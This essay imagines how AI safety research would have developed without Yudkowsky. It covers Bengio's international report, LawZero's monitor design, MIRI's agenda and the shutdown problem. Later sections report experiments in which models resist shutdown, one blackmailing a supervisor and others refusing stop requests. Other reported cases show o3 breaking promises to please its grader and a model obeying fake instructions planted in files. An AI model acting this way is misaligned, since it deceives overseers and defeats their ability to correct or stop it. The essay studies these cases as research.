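Governments listened to Bengio quickly. In November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT came out, the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a report on the science of advanced AI and its risks, and Bengio was commissioned to lead it. *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are Playing Dice* compares the project to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments.

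The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), appeared in February 2026. It reports that more than 100 experts contributed, and that 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated somebody to its advisory panel. The experts had full control over the content. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, they recommended using several safeguards together, along with testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents. If three safeguards each miss one danger in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one danger in a thousand gets past all three. But a model that recognised when people were testing it might defeat several safeguards at once, so the real protection could be much weaker.

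Senior scientists would probably have built a body like this in any version of history. It is authoritative and gives governments a common account of the evidence, but it can only review research that others have already done. If Bengio had led the first such review in a world without a safety field, he would have found plenty of research on bias, privacy and unreliable software, and much less on machines that resist correction.

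The report also needed staff who knew the subject. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) list writers from Harvard, Stanford and Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded in Montreal, and also a chapter lead from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on managing AI risk. The UK AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The institute's chief scientist has been Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on AI debate at OpenAI. Without Yudkowsky, universities could still have supplied many of the writers, but there would have been fewer specialists in catastrophic risk to draw on.

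Existing organisations also helped the two men reach the public. The Future of Life Institute organised the pause letter, and the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton and Bengio were its lead signatories, according to the newsletter Obsolete. They gave these groups a kind of credibility the groups could not get by themselves. One LessWrong commenter on *How Rogue AIs may Arise* found it uniquely useful that the essay came from "an AI person instead of an AI safety person".

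Hinton has not founded a comparable project. He told Zhao that he was too old for further research and now saw his mission as warning people. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, when students at a talk in Toronto asked him for advice, he told them to work on AI safety and named three researchers who already did, including his former student Ilya Sutskever.

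### LawZero

Bengio eventually decided that warnings were not enough. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that in spring 2024 he began the work that became LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montreal. He launched the lab in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would predict and explain things without pursuing goals of its own.

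Scientist AI could be used to supervise other AIs. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action was harmful and block the action if that probability exceeded some threshold, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Choosing the threshold would be difficult. If it were 0.1%, and an agent took 10,000 actions with a risk just below that, about ten would still do harm. A much lower threshold would stop more harmful actions but also block more useful work.

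The supervisor must also be safe. An ordinary language model learns to imitate what people write, including text written to persuade, flatter and deceive. LawZero's researchers want their model to learn the probability that a statement is true, given all the evidence in its training data. They label statements with their context so that the model can learn that somebody wrote that the earth is flat without learning it as a fact. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces a formal argument for the safety of this design. In Bengio's summary, the system could honestly predict what agents would do without choosing its answers to achieve a goal.

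The older field had already discussed this idea. Bostrom told *The New Yorker* in 2015 that one might build an oracle that only answered questions, but he was not sure this would be safer, because agent-like processes might arise inside it. Bengio's May 2023 essay cited a paper on such oracles by Armstrong and a colleague. LawZero has added a detailed method and a formal reply to Bostrom's doubt. How well the reply applies in practice depends on how closely a real network can approximate the ideal predictor.

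LawZero also got much of its first money from the older field. It started with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Schmidt Sciences (Waters, 2025, *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). Tallinn had come to AI risk through Yudkowsky's essays, and Open Philanthropy had come to it partly through people in Yudkowsky's circle. The Gates Foundation, which had no such connection to him, gave a grant in August 2025.

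Governments later offered more money. In February 2026 the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to support LawZero (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). By July LawZero had about 40 staff and hoped to have 100 within a year, though it had not decided what its eventual product would be. In September it announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars, and that it planned to open an office in Berlin and secure its own computing power in Canada (LawZero, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

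Bengio also had support from outside the safety field. LawZero grew out of Mila, where many of its researchers had connections, and governments wanted domestic AI expertise for economic as well as safety reasons. Without the older donors, he would probably have started with a few colleagues and students at Mila and waited another year or two for the money to hire a full team.

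## When the field would have appeared, and in what form

If nobody else had founded the field first, Bengio would probably have done so between 2024 and 2027, depending on how late language models arrived. Any of the earlier candidates might have founded it before him. By about 2015 the real field had a set of shared problems, its first large grants and paid researchers at several institutes, so the delays below count from then. Each delay is a rough guess at how much later the field would have reached that stage if only that route had been open.

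| Route | First dated concern | Contact with Yudkowsky's ideas | What was missing | Likely form | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1959 | None | Somebody to organise | An association to discuss safeguards | Indefinite, since nobody had acted by 2000 |
| Steve Omohundro | 2007 | Close by 2007 | Money, and a reason to start his own institute | A small technical group | 10 years or more |
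| Nick Bostrom | 1998 | Argued with him in 1998, cited him from 2001 | Engineers, and a taste for management | A philosophy institute studying many catastrophes | 3–8 years |
| Stuart Russell | 1995 as a question, 2013 as a warning | Had read him by 2010 | Money and willing colleagues | A university centre | 4–9 years |
| Shane Legg and DeepMind | 2008 | Argued with him by 2008 | Investors | A safety team inside a company | 4–10 years |
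| Machine-learning engineers | 1998, for reward hacking only | None for reward hacking, a good deal for RLHF | A reason to look for failures that had not happened yet | Research on reliability | 8 years or more |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | 2015 and 2023 | Mostly through Bostrom and Russell | Specialists, and research to build on | Expert reviews and publicly funded laboratories | 9–12 years |

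Most of these people had the idea, or could easily have had it, but lacked money or full-time staff. Most were also waiting for AI to improve. Bostrom's institute and Russell both turned to AI safety when machine learning sped up.

The people who might have started the field differed in how much evidence they needed before taking the risk seriously. An argument was enough for Bostrom. Russell also wanted signs of progress, Hinton and Bengio changed course only when they saw a machine that could hold a conversation, and an ordinary engineer would have waited for a failure that upset customers. The people with the most standing and the best laboratories would have started last and had the least time to work on the problem.

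### Counting the chances

The existence of seven routes does not guarantee that one of them would have succeeded. Suppose Oxford, Berkeley and DeepMind had chances of 50%, 40% and 30% of producing a field by 2016. (These figures are invented, and probably generous.) If the three were independent, the probability that all would fail is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the probability that at least one would succeed is 79%.

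The chance of a field appearing would be lower if Oxford, Berkeley and DeepMind all needed the same thing, such as a rich donor who already feared AI. In the extreme case, Berkeley and DeepMind would succeed only if Oxford did too, and the chance would fall to Oxford's 50%.

Reality was probably somewhere in between. Suppose a donor appears in 60% of histories, no route works without one, and the routes are otherwise independent. To keep the same overall chances, Oxford must succeed in 83% of the histories with a donor, Berkeley in 67% and DeepMind in 50%. At least one then succeeds in 97% of those histories, or 58% of all histories.

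Yudkowsky's circle supplied much of what the routes to AI safety had in common, so each route's exposure to that circle matters. Jaan Tallinn, who came to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays, put money into DeepMind, the Puerto Rico conference, Anthropic and LawZero. Because they share a funder, those four are only partly independent evidence that the field was inevitable.

Yudkowsky's absence would also have made each route less likely to succeed. If it had halved all three chances, to 25%, 20% and 15%, the chance that at least one route would have produced a field by 2016 would have been only 49%, even if the routes were independent.

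### Discoveries that several people make

The history of science gives a general reason to doubt that anyone is indispensable. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace each thought of natural selection, and in 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases. Robert Merton's explanation, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), was that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. In 1961 he had gone further and proposed that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those that only one person seems to have made (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

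The argument that AI might be dangerous fits this theory well. Good, Bostrom and Omohundro each found a large part of it, though not entirely independently. But the theory requires many people to be working on the problem, and in 2000 hardly anyone was. Merton warned that when only a few scientists work on a problem, its solution may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. He was arguing against funders who wanted to save money by supporting one team per problem.

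He also pointed out that making a discovery is not enough, because other people have to notice it. Scientists often publish a result that nobody takes up until somebody else finds it again. Good's 1970 proposal for an association is an example.

Merton's own subject, independent discovery, may be a closer parallel to AI safety than calculus is. Over more than a century, many people, including Macaulay, Engels and Einstein, had noticed that scientists make the same discoveries independently, but almost nobody had studied this systematically. Merton blamed this neglect on scientists' discomfort about who deserves credit. Whatever the reason, people can keep rediscovering an idea for generations without anyone building a field on it.

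Merton thought that others would eventually have made a great scientist's discoveries, but that it would have taken a considerable number of people to do so. Applied to Yudkowsky, this suggests that several people would have replaced him, each doing one of his jobs. They would also have had to find one another without Yudkowsky to introduce them.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure how often researchers independently make the same discovery, which lists of examples can't show. In structural biology, where teams deposit their results in a shared database before publication, more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of proteins. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies about a 2.5% chance that someone else will publish a given project first.

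If someone abandons an idea and the chance that anyone else publishes it is 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will publish it within twenty years. Important ideas attract more people, and if the chance of publication is 10% a year, the chance that nobody publishes the idea in that time falls to 12%. Clancy concluded that the most fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect. In 2000, most AI researchers did not consider the control of superintelligence an important problem.

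The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how likely anyone was to found an institute in a given year. Nobody did so in the 35 years between Good's 1965 paper and 2000. The probability of a gap that long is 2.5% if the yearly chance was 10% (0.9³⁵), and 41% if it was 2.5% (0.975³⁵). The yearly chance was therefore probably no more than a few per cent. If it had stayed at 2.5% after 2000, there would have been an even chance of someone founding an institute within another 27 years.

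The chance of a substitute for Yudkowsky appearing almost certainly rose over time. Computers were getting faster, the Extropians had spent the 1990s discussing superintelligence, and Bostrom had an institute by 2005. But a substitute would have been likely within two or three years only if that chance rose very sharply just as Yudkowsky came along.

### When a leading scientist dies

Economists have studied what happens to fields that lose their leading figure. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. For each paper that a scientist had led in the last five years of life, they used an algorithm to find the articles closest to it in content, and they treated each such group as a small subfield. They compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with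 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive, to account for general trends in publishing.

After a scientist's death, the number of articles by their former co-authors fell by 20.7%. Articles by everyone else rose by 8.6% on average, and after five years the rise fully made up for the loss. The newcomers' output of articles in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while their output of little-cited articles hardly changed. Most of the newcomers came from other fields, and most of the growth came from articles that did not cite the dead scientist.

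Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge an eminent scientist. These scientists do not seem to have kept people out by controlling grants or journals.

This study is a fair guide to what would have happened if Yudkowsky had given up AI in 2015, but a much poorer guide to what would have happened if he had never started. In the first case, his colleagues might have written less, and people who had kept their distance might have written more. When a life scientist died, the subfield still had its journals, grants and trained researchers, and newcomers could see that there was a place to fill. In 2000 AI safety had none of these and was not yet a science. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results even to sciences organised differently from the life sciences.

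The professors who met at Asilomar in 2009 also had a different reason for staying away. They thought the subject premature and a little embarrassing, and were not in awe of Yudkowsky. Awe is a more plausible explanation within his own circle. The study gives some reason to expect that others would have filled Yudkowsky's place in the 2010s, but almost none to expect it in 2000.

### Five dates

Some steps towards a field would have been delayed more than others. The ranges below are judgements, and the true date should fall inside them about two times in three.

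| Step | In reality | Without Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes the full argument | 2003–2008 | 2006–2013 |
| Somebody is paid to work mainly on the problem | 2000–2003 | 2008–2014 |
| Researchers have a technical agenda | 2013–2016 | 2017–2022 |
| Donors give $10 million or more in a year | 2015 | 2018–2025 |
| Governments take up loss of control | 2023 | 2024–2028 |

The argument would have been the easiest part of the field to develop without Yudkowsky, since Bostrom and Omohundro could have supplied most of it. Bostrom would probably also have seen how hard it is to specify good motives when he tried to write down the moral system he had in mind, either for his 2008 volume on global catastrophes or for the book that followed.

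Bostrom's institute would probably have paid the first salary for AI safety work, once it turned from human enhancement to AI. Without Yudkowsky's institute, Bostrom might have spent more of his own time on AI, because nobody else would have been covering it. If he counts as a paid AI safety researcher from 2005, the delay is only two to five years. A full-time post probably wouldn't have appeared until machine learning began to improve quickly.

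A technical agenda needed people who could build things. Russell's plan for a retreat suggests that one would have appeared around 2018, or later if he had become alarmed later. Christiano might have produced one by himself at about the same time. The late end of the range covers the possibility that neither man found enough colleagues and the agenda grew out of work on fixing chatbots.

The date of the first large donations is the hardest to estimate because it depends on a few individuals. Musk was rich and easily alarmed, and he could have made the same donation in almost any year. Tallinn probably would not have been involved, and Open Philanthropy would have started funding the field later. Government agencies would surely have funded it more readily once a chatbot had become famous.

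Governments would have been the least affected. They acted within a year of ChatGPT's release, so most of any delay in their response would have come from ChatGPT arriving later. A sceptic in one online discussion noted that a government's statements about its AI policy mostly concerned deepfake pornography and jobs, and inferred that it might have acted without any safety movement. That is plausible for AI policy in general, but less so for policy on losing control of AI, because ministers had heard about that risk from scientists whose public statements the existing safety organisations had arranged.

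Without Yudkowsky, the delay would have been longest for the first paid jobs in the field, at roughly a decade, and shortest for government involvement, at perhaps two or three years. The later steps depended more on progress in AI, and Yudkowsky had less effect on that progress than on the people who worried about it.

A field with staff, shared problems and regular funding would therefore most likely have existed by about 2020, give or take three years, which is about five years later than it actually did. Having several routes to such a field would have shortened the delay only slightly, because so many of them depended on the same donors and advances in AI.

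How long the field would have had before powerful AI arrived matters more. In reality, nearly eight years passed between the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 and the release of ChatGPT. If the field had begun in early 2020 and its equivalent of ChatGPT had come two years late, the field would have had nearly five years. In a worse case, with the field beginning in 2023 and the chatbot coming only one year late, it would have had less than a year.

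The field would most likely have been a university subject with two centres. Philosophers at Oxford would have studied AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and computer scientists at Berkeley would have studied how machines can learn what people want. Companies would have added teams to make their products reliable, and these teams might soon have employed more people than the two university centres. People without a degree would have found it hard to join the field, and there might have been no independent institute like Yudkowsky's, which could hire whomever it liked.

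### Other people's alternative histories

Several people online have described a world without Yudkowsky. In the most detailed version, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies sell language models as dull office software, and nobody spends heavily on very large models until the mid-2020s.

Then a telecoms company judges its customer-service agent by how many complaints it closes per minute, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. An agent in charge of warehouse robots delays repairs until just after a reporting period ends. Companies respond by buying monitoring dashboards, and a few laboratories study such failures because downtime costs money. By 2027 companies are spending billions on models and have far better chips than they had in 2024, so AI advances faster than it did in reality.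 By 2028 people are handing AI control of most of their infrastructure, and safety research has barely begun.

The author admits that a story is not evidence, and this one changes far too much to isolate Yudkowsky's effect. In it, Russell and Hinton never worried and nobody took AGI seriously outside science fiction, which also rules out Bostrom's work. Yet Bostrom and Russell had both raised the question by 1998, and Hinton's alarm in 2023 came largely from language models, which still exist in the story. An unrelated event also helps bring about the fast ending. During the pandemic, European regulators press ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines, into licensing its technology to others, and chips later become plentiful. One reader suspected that the story needed more than one point of divergence, and the ASML licensing is surely one.

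The description of how companies respond to faults is more convincing. In reply to critics, the author argued that engineers who thought of their models as parrots would treat mistakes as an error rate to reduce and see no reason to prepare for more capable systems. Engineers responded in much the same way to the bicycle that rode in circles.

The reader who expected AI in 2025 to be only six months to a year behind has the better case on timing, since Google already had what it needed. But this reader, who also imagined a history without Bostrom, still expected less concern about doom and less work on alignment. The two readers disagree about how fast AI would have advanced but agree that safety would have received less attention.

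Another reader suggested the alarm could have come from AI companions. If a company's chatbots had driven users to suicide, politicians might have started asking how to give language models human values. The reader then decided this was unlikely, because so little had been done about Meta's badly behaved chatbots. Even if politicians had responded, the result would more likely have been rules to protect users than research on controlling machines more capable than their makers.

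The scenario closest to what happened comes from the researcher who guessed that AI safety would be "somewhat but not incredibly different" without Yudkowsky, though probably substantially worse. In it, Bostrom, Carl Shulman and Holden Karnofsky are still involved. Christiano still comes across the arguments, perhaps more slowly, and may write more for the public because LessWrong doesn't exist. The researcher was unsure whether effective altruists would have recruited more or fewer people between 2016 and 2020, because they would have had less evidence that recruiting worked but more people left who were easy to recruit.

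This is the most believable published guess, and it is compatible with a delay of about five years. Its weak point is that nobody has shown that Shulman was independent of Yudkowsky. Without Shulman, Karnofsky might first have encountered the argument in Bostrom's book, which would probably have been delayed too.

The field could also have appeared just as early but achieved less. *evalu's shortform* describes a hypothetical field that still attracts clever and passionate people, but they repeat whatever spreads easily, avoid disagreeing with their allies and are too panicked to think carefully. evalu credits Yudkowsky and his early colleagues with preventing this by tying AI safety to an interest in clear reasoning. A commenter replied that effective altruists and GiveWell had brought their own good habits of thought.

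## How research agendas would have differed

A field with different founders would also have worked on different problems. Any founders would have had to think about how to switch a machine off, for example, but they would have asked different questions about it. Yudkowsky's institute wanted to know what a machine would have to value to let people switch it off. Academic AI researchers would have looked for a kind of program they could prove would stop, and safety engineers would have checked whether the person operating the switch was paying attention.

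| | Yudkowsky's institute (MIRI) | Academic AI | Safety engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem | What an ideal agent, far more intelligent than people, would do | How to keep a known kind of program within limits | How a system could hurt people in use |
| Methods | Decision theory, logic, toy models | Algorithms, proofs, benchmarks | Hazard analysis, tests, accident investigation |
| Standard of success | Understanding why a superintelligence would be safe before anyone builds it | A theorem, or a better score | Evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use |

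### MIRI's ideal agent

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition as an answer to what a powerful AI should want. Ten years later his colleagues still considered that question mostly philosophical. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014) concentrated on how to build a machine that would reliably pursue any goal at all and let people correct it. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, including ones on decision theory, correctable agents and learning human values.

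Soares and Fallenstein did not think testing alone could show that a superintelligence was safe. They gave the example of a program that designed circuits by trial and error. Its makers wanted an oscillator, which produces a regular signal, but the program turned part of the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this trick in a simulation that contained only the parts its makers thought relevant. A superintelligence could find much stranger tricks, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted to understand in advance why it would behave well.

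MIRI's researchers compared their task to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not dictate the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches a tree of all possible moves. Nobody could build this player, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts were meant to approximate. MIRI wanted a similar account of intelligence in general.

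One problem on the agenda involves a machine that plays a game against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both betray, each gets 1. If only one betrays, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the copy does, a machine gets 1 more by betraying, so under standard causal reasoning it should betray. But identical programs make identical choices, so two machines that reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 2. MIRI wanted a decision theory that gets such cases right.

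The agenda left out some practical work. Soares and Fallenstein called program verification (proving that software does what its designers specified) "absolutely crucial", but omitted it because plenty of people were already studying it. They wanted to work on problems that ordinary AI research might never solve. The agenda therefore makes MIRI's view of safety look more eccentric than it was.

### Why a reward for shutting down backfires

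The agenda's best-known problem is how to make a machine "corrigible", meaning that it cooperates when people try to correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies a machine with a shutdown button. The machine acts, its programmers press the button or don't, and it acts again. It earns rewards for its work if they leave the button alone, and a fixed reward for shutting down if they press it.

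As with the coffee machine, the machine has a reason to prevent a shutdown if the reward is too small and to cause one if it is too large. Suppose the work is worth 10 and there is a 30% chance that the programmers will press the button. The machine could cut that chance to 10% by distracting them or raise it to 90% by alarming them. Either would take effort and leave its work worth 9.

If the reward is 2, behaving normally is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and distracting the programmers is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. If the reward is 12, behaving normally is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6, and alarming the programmers is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.7.

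With these figures, any reward between 5.5 and about 10.2 avoids both problems. But a cleverer machine could manipulate people more easily. If doing so lowers its utility by only 0.01, the safe range shrinks to roughly 9.96 to 10. And if the machine finds a way to make its work worth 20, a reward of 8, which used to be safe, becomes too low.

Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) had suggested avoiding this by making an AI indifferent to whether people destroy it. In the version that Soares and colleagues tested, a machine that people shut down receives the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, so it gains nothing by distracting or alarming anyone.

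This fails in a stranger way, because it gives the machine a reason to arrange its own shutdown whenever it is unlucky. Suppose the machine's work is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the machine just watches, its expected value is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the work is worth 10, and the machine would receive the same 10 as compensation after tails.

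An indifferent machine also wouldn't go to even slight trouble to make other machines obey the shutdown button. If it wrote the software for the heavy machinery on a building site, pressing the button might shut it down but leave the machinery running.

Soares and colleagues found no solution. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) instead proposes an AI that wants to be shut down. If it escaped human control, it would switch itself off and do no further harm. Goldstein thinks the AI's incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down is a less serious problem than Soares and colleagues suggested.

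The shutdown problem may also matter less than it seems. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that a machine could care about people's wishes as well as its work, and that a catastrophe would frustrate many goals, including some of the machine's own. Thorstad also describes a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. A machine could likewise prefer to keep working unless somebody asks it to stop. This is a fair reply to the claim that wanting to continue always means refusing to stop. But Soares and colleagues were equally worried about machines that prevent people from asking, much as a dog can learn to eat where nobody will see it.

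### What academics publish

Academics would have started with existing computer programs. If a robot that learns by trial and error might bump into people, a researcher could set a limit on collisions and write an algorithm that earns as much reward as possible without exceeding it. The researcher would then prove that the algorithm respects the limit, or measure how often it fails. Russell's off-switch model shows that academics could study human control in this way too, although its question came partly from MIRI.

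*AI Safety for Everyone*, by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), gives the best available picture of such research. They searched two large databases for papers published up to 1 November 2023 that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by looking for work related to 11 influential papers. They read these in two stages and kept the 383 that were mainly about AI, gave safety as a reason for the work, and were useful beyond one narrow application.

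The papers fell into eight groups according to the kind of risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual cases, such as a classifier that fails because its training examples were labelled wrongly. The next largest dealt with poor monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing why a neural network gives a particular answer. The smallest contained most of what MIRI cared about, including corrigibility, machines that rewrite themselves, and superintelligence. About 10% of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without testing them. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reported that roughly two-thirds proposed or tested a practical remedy and that very few dealt explicitly with extinction.

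Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mostly left out preprints and online forums, where MIRI and its allies did much of their writing, so the review understates their share of the field. This omission partly helps in estimating what would have happened without Yudkowsky, because the remaining papers are closer to what universities would have produced anyway. But searching for "robust" was bound to bring in many papers on noisy data. The researchers they reviewed also worked in a world where MIRI existed, and some of the 11 starting papers were by people worried about superintelligence.

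### Learning from accidents

*Historical Roots (1950–2015)*, an online history of AI safety, traces the engineering approach to Nancy Leveson, who argued that safety belongs to a whole system rather than to any one component. A system can kill someone even when every part works as its designers intended. Engineers using her approach first list the ways people could get hurt, then work out which combinations of equipment, staff and rules would let each one happen.

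*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) applied a similar approach to the best-known list of problems from machine-learning engineers, in which Amodei and colleagues had proposed sorting accidents by where the technical design went wrong. Raji and Dobbe compared three of the list's five problems with real failures and found that much of the trouble lay outside the software.

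In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Journalists focused on the software, which had not recognised a pedestrian outside a crossing. But Uber expected the car to make mistakes, so it had an operator on board, who was looking at a phone. Managers could review operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture".

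In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car's software did not distinguish the white side of a lorry from the sky. The car would have passed any test of corrigibility, because the driver could have taken control instantly at any time. But the driver had come to rely on the software and did nothing.

The third case was a system IBM built to advise a Texas hospital on cancer treatment, on which the hospital spent $62 million. Privacy law kept the system from using patients' records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles. A new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer after a trial that included only four lung-cancer patients, but four cases were too few to change the system's recommendations.

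An engineering field would have been well prepared for an operator distracted by a phone, but less so for a machine that behaves differently when its inputs suggest a manager is watching. Kasirzadeh replies to such worries that safety engineering has always grown by small steps, as early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict rules. That is a good argument for starting with present dangers, but aircraft, unlike such a machine, don't change their behavior to pass an inspection.

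A university origin would not necessarily have led to Leveson's approach either. Bengio and many other academics wrote the International AI Safety Report, and *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticised it from the standpoint of system safety.

### Sooner, later or never

Without Yudkowsky, accident investigation and the study of how people use machines would probably have entered AI safety sooner. So would safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In reality, the search for reusable safety case templates continued in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). In 2025, Kasirzadeh was still proposing that AI developers copy aviation's confidential database of near misses.

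*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that safety practices for the most advanced AI often don't fit established risk management. If risk managers had founded the field, those practices would presumably fit better. But risk managers' standards were written for narrower systems, and many would have needed rewriting when language models arrived.

Research on noisy data and adversarial examples would have appeared about when it did, but work on corrigibility would have come later. Russell or Bostrom would probably have developed the idea, but perhaps only after software agents had started to ignore instructions.

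Some of MIRI's topics might never have become part of AI safety. One was how a machine could trust a more intelligent successor that reasons in the same way. Gödel proved that a consistent and sufficiently powerful system of logic cannot prove its own consistency, so a machine that relies on such a system has trouble proving that a successor using the same system is reliable. Logicians would have kept studying such puzzles without Yudkowsky, but companies and governments probably would not have paid for them as safety research. Another topic, how identical copies of an agent should play a game with each other, may prove more useful now that companies run many copies of one model at once.

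### Would the ideas be better by now?

The researcher who thought the field's ideas might be better without Yudkowsky argued that most of the ideas he spread came from other people, and that his most original ones don't look very good. The researcher thought he was good at naming things, explaining why they mattered and seeing early that AI was important. Another critic thought Yudkowsky had focused on far-fetched dangers, such as a virus that kills everyone at once, and neglected ordinary pandemics, cyberattacks and military robots.

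The main reply is that early theorists described some dangers years before any machine could show them. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 allow a partial test.

The strongest case for the theorists comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They wanted to know whether a model does what its developers want or what it thinks its grader, the automated process that scores it, will reward. Normally nobody can tell, because the grader rewards what the developers want.

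Researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents which said that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task.

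The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% if it believed the grader wanted honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, though it was weaker in some kinds of task. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leaders, with no grader involved, the model's behaviour changed much less over training, so it had become more sensitive to the grader in particular.

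Theorists had anticipated this. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that a machine built to maximise a reward signal would tend to seize control of the signal, and that punishing it for trying would only teach it to deceive its programmers until it was strong enough to succeed. The o3 model did not seize control of its reward signal, and theory could not have predicted how quickly its focus on the grader would grow. The finding therefore draws on both theory and experiment. But in the 1990s Bostrom had already described a machine that rewards itself, so the field could have had the basic idea without MIRI.

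The evidence on shutdown is more mixed. In a 2025 experiment that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Ten years earlier, Soares and colleagues had listed psychological manipulation among the ways a machine might keep people from pressing its shutdown button. But the experimenters were probably looking for this behavior because they knew the theory.

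In another experiment, three leading models, including o3, usually kept solving problems after a warning that asking for the next one would shut them down. According to Thorstad, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. An engineer would have first suspected unclear instructions, which were apparently the cause in this case.

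Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, ran a much larger test. They inserted requests to stop into recorded programming tasks and gave seven current models a way to check that a request was genuine. In 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% or 1.4% of the time, depending on the set of tasks. Some models said they had work to finish, which is the reason Omohundro would have expected. Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine but still put off stopping because its work was "complete and unsubmitted".

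On the set of tasks with the most failures, however, the most common stated reason for not stopping was that the request looked suspicious. Anthropic's Fable 5 failed to stop in 23% of trials on those tasks when it had no way to check requests, and in none when it could check them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite weakness, obeying 26 of 32 fake requests that Biyani and colleagues had hidden in files it was reading. The 2015 paper on corrigibility did not cover the problem of telling real requests from fake ones, because its model assumes that the machine always detects correctly whether its programmers have pressed the button. Researchers found this problem through experiments, and a security engineer might have thought of it without any theory of superintelligence.

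But theorists had helped bring about the experiment. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who had extended the mathematics of the shutdown problem, co-wrote the paper, which cites Omohundro, Bostrom and Soares as part of the motivation for the tests.

The critics are therefore probably right about much of MIRI's agenda. Neither of these 2026 experiments needed its work on self-reference or on games between copies, and researchers in a field that began with engineers would have known more about operators, instructions and forged requests. The critics are less convincing about machines that resist control. By 2026 any company could have noticed a model cheating on its tests, but without the older theory it would have had much less reason to ask whether a model that passed them honestly did so only to please the grader.

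## How culture and strategy would have differed

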